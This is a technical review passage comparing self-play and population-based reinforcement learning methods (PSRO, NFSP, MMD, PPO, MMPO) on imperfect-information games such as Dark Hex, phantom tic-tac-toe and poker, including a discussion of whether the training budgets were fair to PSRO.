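Even when its responses start from a pre-trained policy, PSRO has to train new ones every round and fill in a growing payoff table. Simpler methods learn continuously from self-play and end with one policy per player. In the largest comparison so far, PSRO did much worse than the simplest of these methods, but the comparison tested only the original version of PSRO, with a small training budget.

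### Learning an average policy

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates fictitious play without training a separate response for each round. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) give each player two neural networks. One learns a best response from a memory of recent games, and the other learns an average policy by imitating everything the first has done since training began.

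In each game, a player follows the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise. Opponents therefore mostly face the average policy and learn to beat it, as fictitious play requires. If players always followed the average network, that network would get no new best responses to imitate.

The imitation memory held 2 million examples in Leduc poker. Once it was full, new examples replaced old ones at random, so that every example collected during the run was equally likely to be in it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the best-response network had spent equal time on each option, the memory would hold an even mixture of the three. A memory of only the latest examples might contain nothing but paper, and the players would again be learning to beat only the latest opponent. When Heinrich and Silver tried such a memory, training diverged. With random replacement, NFSP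 reached an exploitability of 0.06.

NFSP needs no payoff table, and it stores only two networks per player no matter how long it runs. In the 2017 Leduc experiment, it ended closer to equilibrium than PSRO. But like fictitious play, it gives poor early responses as much weight as later ones.

### Updating a single policy

Regularised self-play keeps only the current policy and adds penalties that stop it from cycling. A well-known example is magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. In each situation, the new policy π maximises

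(expected value of the action) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first penalty pulls π towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet. If the magnet chooses actions uniformly at random, this penalty discourages predictable play. The second penalty keeps π close to the current policy πₜ, so that it changes gradually. If q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the solution gives a a probability proportional to

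[πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) exp(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

When two players of rock-paper-scissors are close to the even mixture and both update with η = 1, each update moves them about 15% further from it if α = 0, but about 4% closer if α = 0.2 and the magnet is uniform.

The magnet also shifts the point where learning settles. With a uniform magnet, an action that earns 1 less than another ends up e^(−1/α) times as likely, or 0.7% as likely when α = 0.2. In the four-strategy game from earlier, W's probability would therefore stay above zero. Game theorists call this settling point a quantal response equilibrium, and it is generally still exploitable.

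Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) avoids this problem by periodically replacing the magnet with the current policy. *NashDreamer* explains that this solves a series of penalised games whose solutions converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that, in sequential games with hidden information, a policy-gradient method converges in self-play to an equilibrium of the penalised game. The guarantee covers the best policy produced during the run, which may not be the last.

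### The 2025 comparison

PPO, the algorithm that trains the pursuers in the 2023 chase method, already limits the size of each update and usually rewards randomness. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that well-tuned PPO and similar methods would do at least as well as methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation.

They tested this on Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, phantom tic-tac-toe, and 3-by-3 Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces. They also used "abrupt" versions of the two board games, where a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

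The seven algorithms were PSRO, NFSP, R-NaD, MMD, PPO, a PPO variant called PPG, and ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five combinations with ten new seeds each, another 1,750 runs, so that lucky tuning runs wouldn't affect the final results. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

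To compute exact exploitability, their program lists the probability that each player's own choices allow each sequence of actions. It combines the opponent's list with the game's payoffs to find the value of every sequence, generating the payoffs as needed because they would not all fit in memory. It then works backwards through the player's information sets, choosing the best action in each.

PPO, PPG and MMD performed best, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse, while PSRO was "largely noncompetitive". PSRO did poorly in phantom tic-tac-toe and both abrupt games, and lost heavily in direct matches.

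Rudolph and colleagues also tested PSRO with longer training for each response. The table shows PSRO's exploitability across 50 combinations of settings, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The "best tenth" is the value that a tenth of the combinations matched or beat.

| Game | Best tenth, 125–8,000 games per response | Median | Best tenth, 2,500–160,000 games per response | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
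| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

By comparison, opponents trained against MMD policies won only about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. The true figures may be higher, since stronger opponents might exist, but the gap is very large.

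PSRO had some success only in Dark Hex, where several combinations of settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. This may be because the first player in Dark Hex has a deterministic policy that always wins, so one good policy is enough for an equilibrium, whatever the second player does. In the other three board games, the first player's equilibrium payoffs are about 0.38, 0.55 and 0.67. These games have no dice or cards, so two deterministic policies always produce a win, a loss or a draw, and a fractional payoff means that at least one player must randomise. PSRO's learners produced nearly deterministic policies, so PSRO would have had to find and mix several good ones.

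Fictitious play with exact best responses shows a similar pattern. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was close to zero in Dark Hex but still about 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe, where a version of counterfactual regret minimisation had reached 0.0004. Because these best responses were exact, poor training can't be the only reason that methods based on best responses are slow in these games, although PSRO chooses its weights differently from fictitious play.

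### Was the budget fair to PSRO?

Ten million steps is very little for PSRO. Zhang and colleagues gave each method more than 150 million in 13-card Goofspiel, and McAleer and colleagues used 750,000 steps for a single response in Liar's Dice. With a fixed total, training each response for longer leaves fewer rounds. If a game lasts ten steps, training two responses for 160,000 games each takes 3.2 million steps in total, so ten million steps allow only three rounds. This probably explains why longer training made PSRO's results worse.

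Rudolph and colleagues don't say whether the games used to fill the payoff table counted towards the 10 million steps. With ten-step games and the default settings of 1,000 games per response and 1,000 per payoff entry, PSRO could run for 500 rounds if only the training games counted, but only 29 if the payoff games counted too.

PPO, PPG, MMD and R-NaD trained one network to play both seats, while PSRO and NFSP trained separate networks for each seat. *Pipeline PSRO* had reported that a shared policy was more efficient, so using separate networks may have put PSRO at a disadvantage.

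Tuning may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods. Their default weight on the reward for randomness came from Sokota and colleagues, who had already tested MMD on two of the five games, while PSRO's defaults came mostly from example programs in the OpenSpiel library. But poor tuning may have made PPO look weak in earlier studies. The best weights on the reward for randomness were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular reinforcement-learning libraries set them between 0 and 0.01.

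Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested only the original PSRO, four of their games resemble one another, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. Their results are good evidence against using the original PSRO with a small budget in games like these. The results don't show how PSRO would compare after 100 million steps, or how newer versions such as Global PSRO would do.

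### Games with continuous actions

A second comparison covers games where players choose from a continuous range, such as any bet between 0.25 and 2 chips. PPO normally represents such a choice with a single bell curve, which can't mix between two separate bets. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) introduces MMPO, which uses several bell curves and learns the position, width and probability of each. MMPO trains this policy in self-play with a periodically updated magnet.

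Experiments compared MMPO with PSRO, NFSP and PPO on continuous versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker, and on two versions of Sequential Blotto, in which players secretly commit resources over three or five turns. Each PSRO response was a PPO policy that drew its actions from a single bell curve. MMPO matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples.

With longer training, however, PSRO came closer to equilibrium than MMPO. Kubíček and colleagues explain that PSRO adds another bell curve every round, while MMPO had only four in the sequential games. PSRO also came closer in the Glicksberg–Gross game, a single-move game whose equilibrium spreads over an interval, so no finite number of bell curves can match it exactly. Given enough training time, a growing population can therefore represent mixtures that a policy with a fixed number of curves can't.

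This comparison measured both interactions with the game and running time. MMPO also did better early on when measured by running time, which should include the payoff simulations (20,000 samples per entry in the sequential games). Each result is an average over five seeds. Exploitability was exact only in Kuhn poker, and PPO opponents were used to find lower bounds in the other sequential games. Some estimates in Blotto were negative, so small differences there mean little.

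Plain PPO did well in Leduc but couldn't represent a good enough mixture in the other three sequential games, so its success in the 2025 comparison doesn't carry over to every kind of game. MMPO also scaled to full no-limit Texas hold'em. Four days of training on one graphics processor produced a policy about as strong as Slumbot, a successor to the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition. Kubíček and colleagues didn't run PSRO on that game.

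### What a population still offers

PSRO can use any procedure that finds a good response, such as a shortest-path search, a comparison of exits or a language model that writes programs. Policy-gradient self-play needs policies that it can adjust in small steps, so it can't use such procedures directly. PSRO is most attractive when at least one player has a fast and reliable way to find a best response.

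When both players' responses are exact, PSRO also has a reliable stopping test, which regularised self-play lacks. In regularised self-play, a policy that has stopped changing may have reached the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can still be exploitable in the real one. When PSRO's responses come from reinforcement learning, though, users of either method have to train separate opponents to check the result.

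PSRO's population is also useful because a user can see which policies beat which, or use them as opponents for a new program. Self-play can offer some of this if the program saves old versions of its policy. Kubíček and colleagues played saved versions of their poker policy against one another and found that later versions kept improving against earlier ones, even though results against Slumbot barely changed. But saved versions are all stages of one policy, whereas PSRO trains each policy in its population to exploit a particular mixture of opponents.

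### Do these results apply to a pre-trained base policy?

Neither comparison included PSRO with a base policy. Kubíček and colleagues don't mention a warm start. Rudolph and colleagues don't say how they initialised each response, but they used OpenSpiel's PSRO program, which according to Lian copies earlier networks by default, so their responses may have started from networks trained in previous rounds.

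Some of PSRO's weaknesses would remain with a base policy. If an equilibrium needs many different policies, PSRO still has to find them all, and the payoff table grows just as fast. Pre-training would help most with the trade-off between training each response well and running enough rounds. If fine-tuning for a few thousand games produced a strong response, PSRO could fit more useful rounds into 10 million steps, though the steps spent on pre-training would have to count toward that total. Nobody has tested this in the games Rudolph and colleagues used.

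The pursuit experiments leave a similar gap, because Li and colleagues didn't compare their pre-trained method with regularised self-play. NSGZero did better than the pre-trained method on four of Zhuang and colleagues' six street maps, so pre-training doesn't guarantee an advantage over methods without a population.

A base policy could also help competing methods. Regularised self-play could start from the same pre-trained network and use it as the magnet, penalising the policy for moving away from it, which would discourage the policy from forgetting its basic skills. AlphaStar benefited greatly from a similar penalty for moving away from human play. If self-play benefited as much as PSRO did, pre-training would make both methods faster without changing which one is better.
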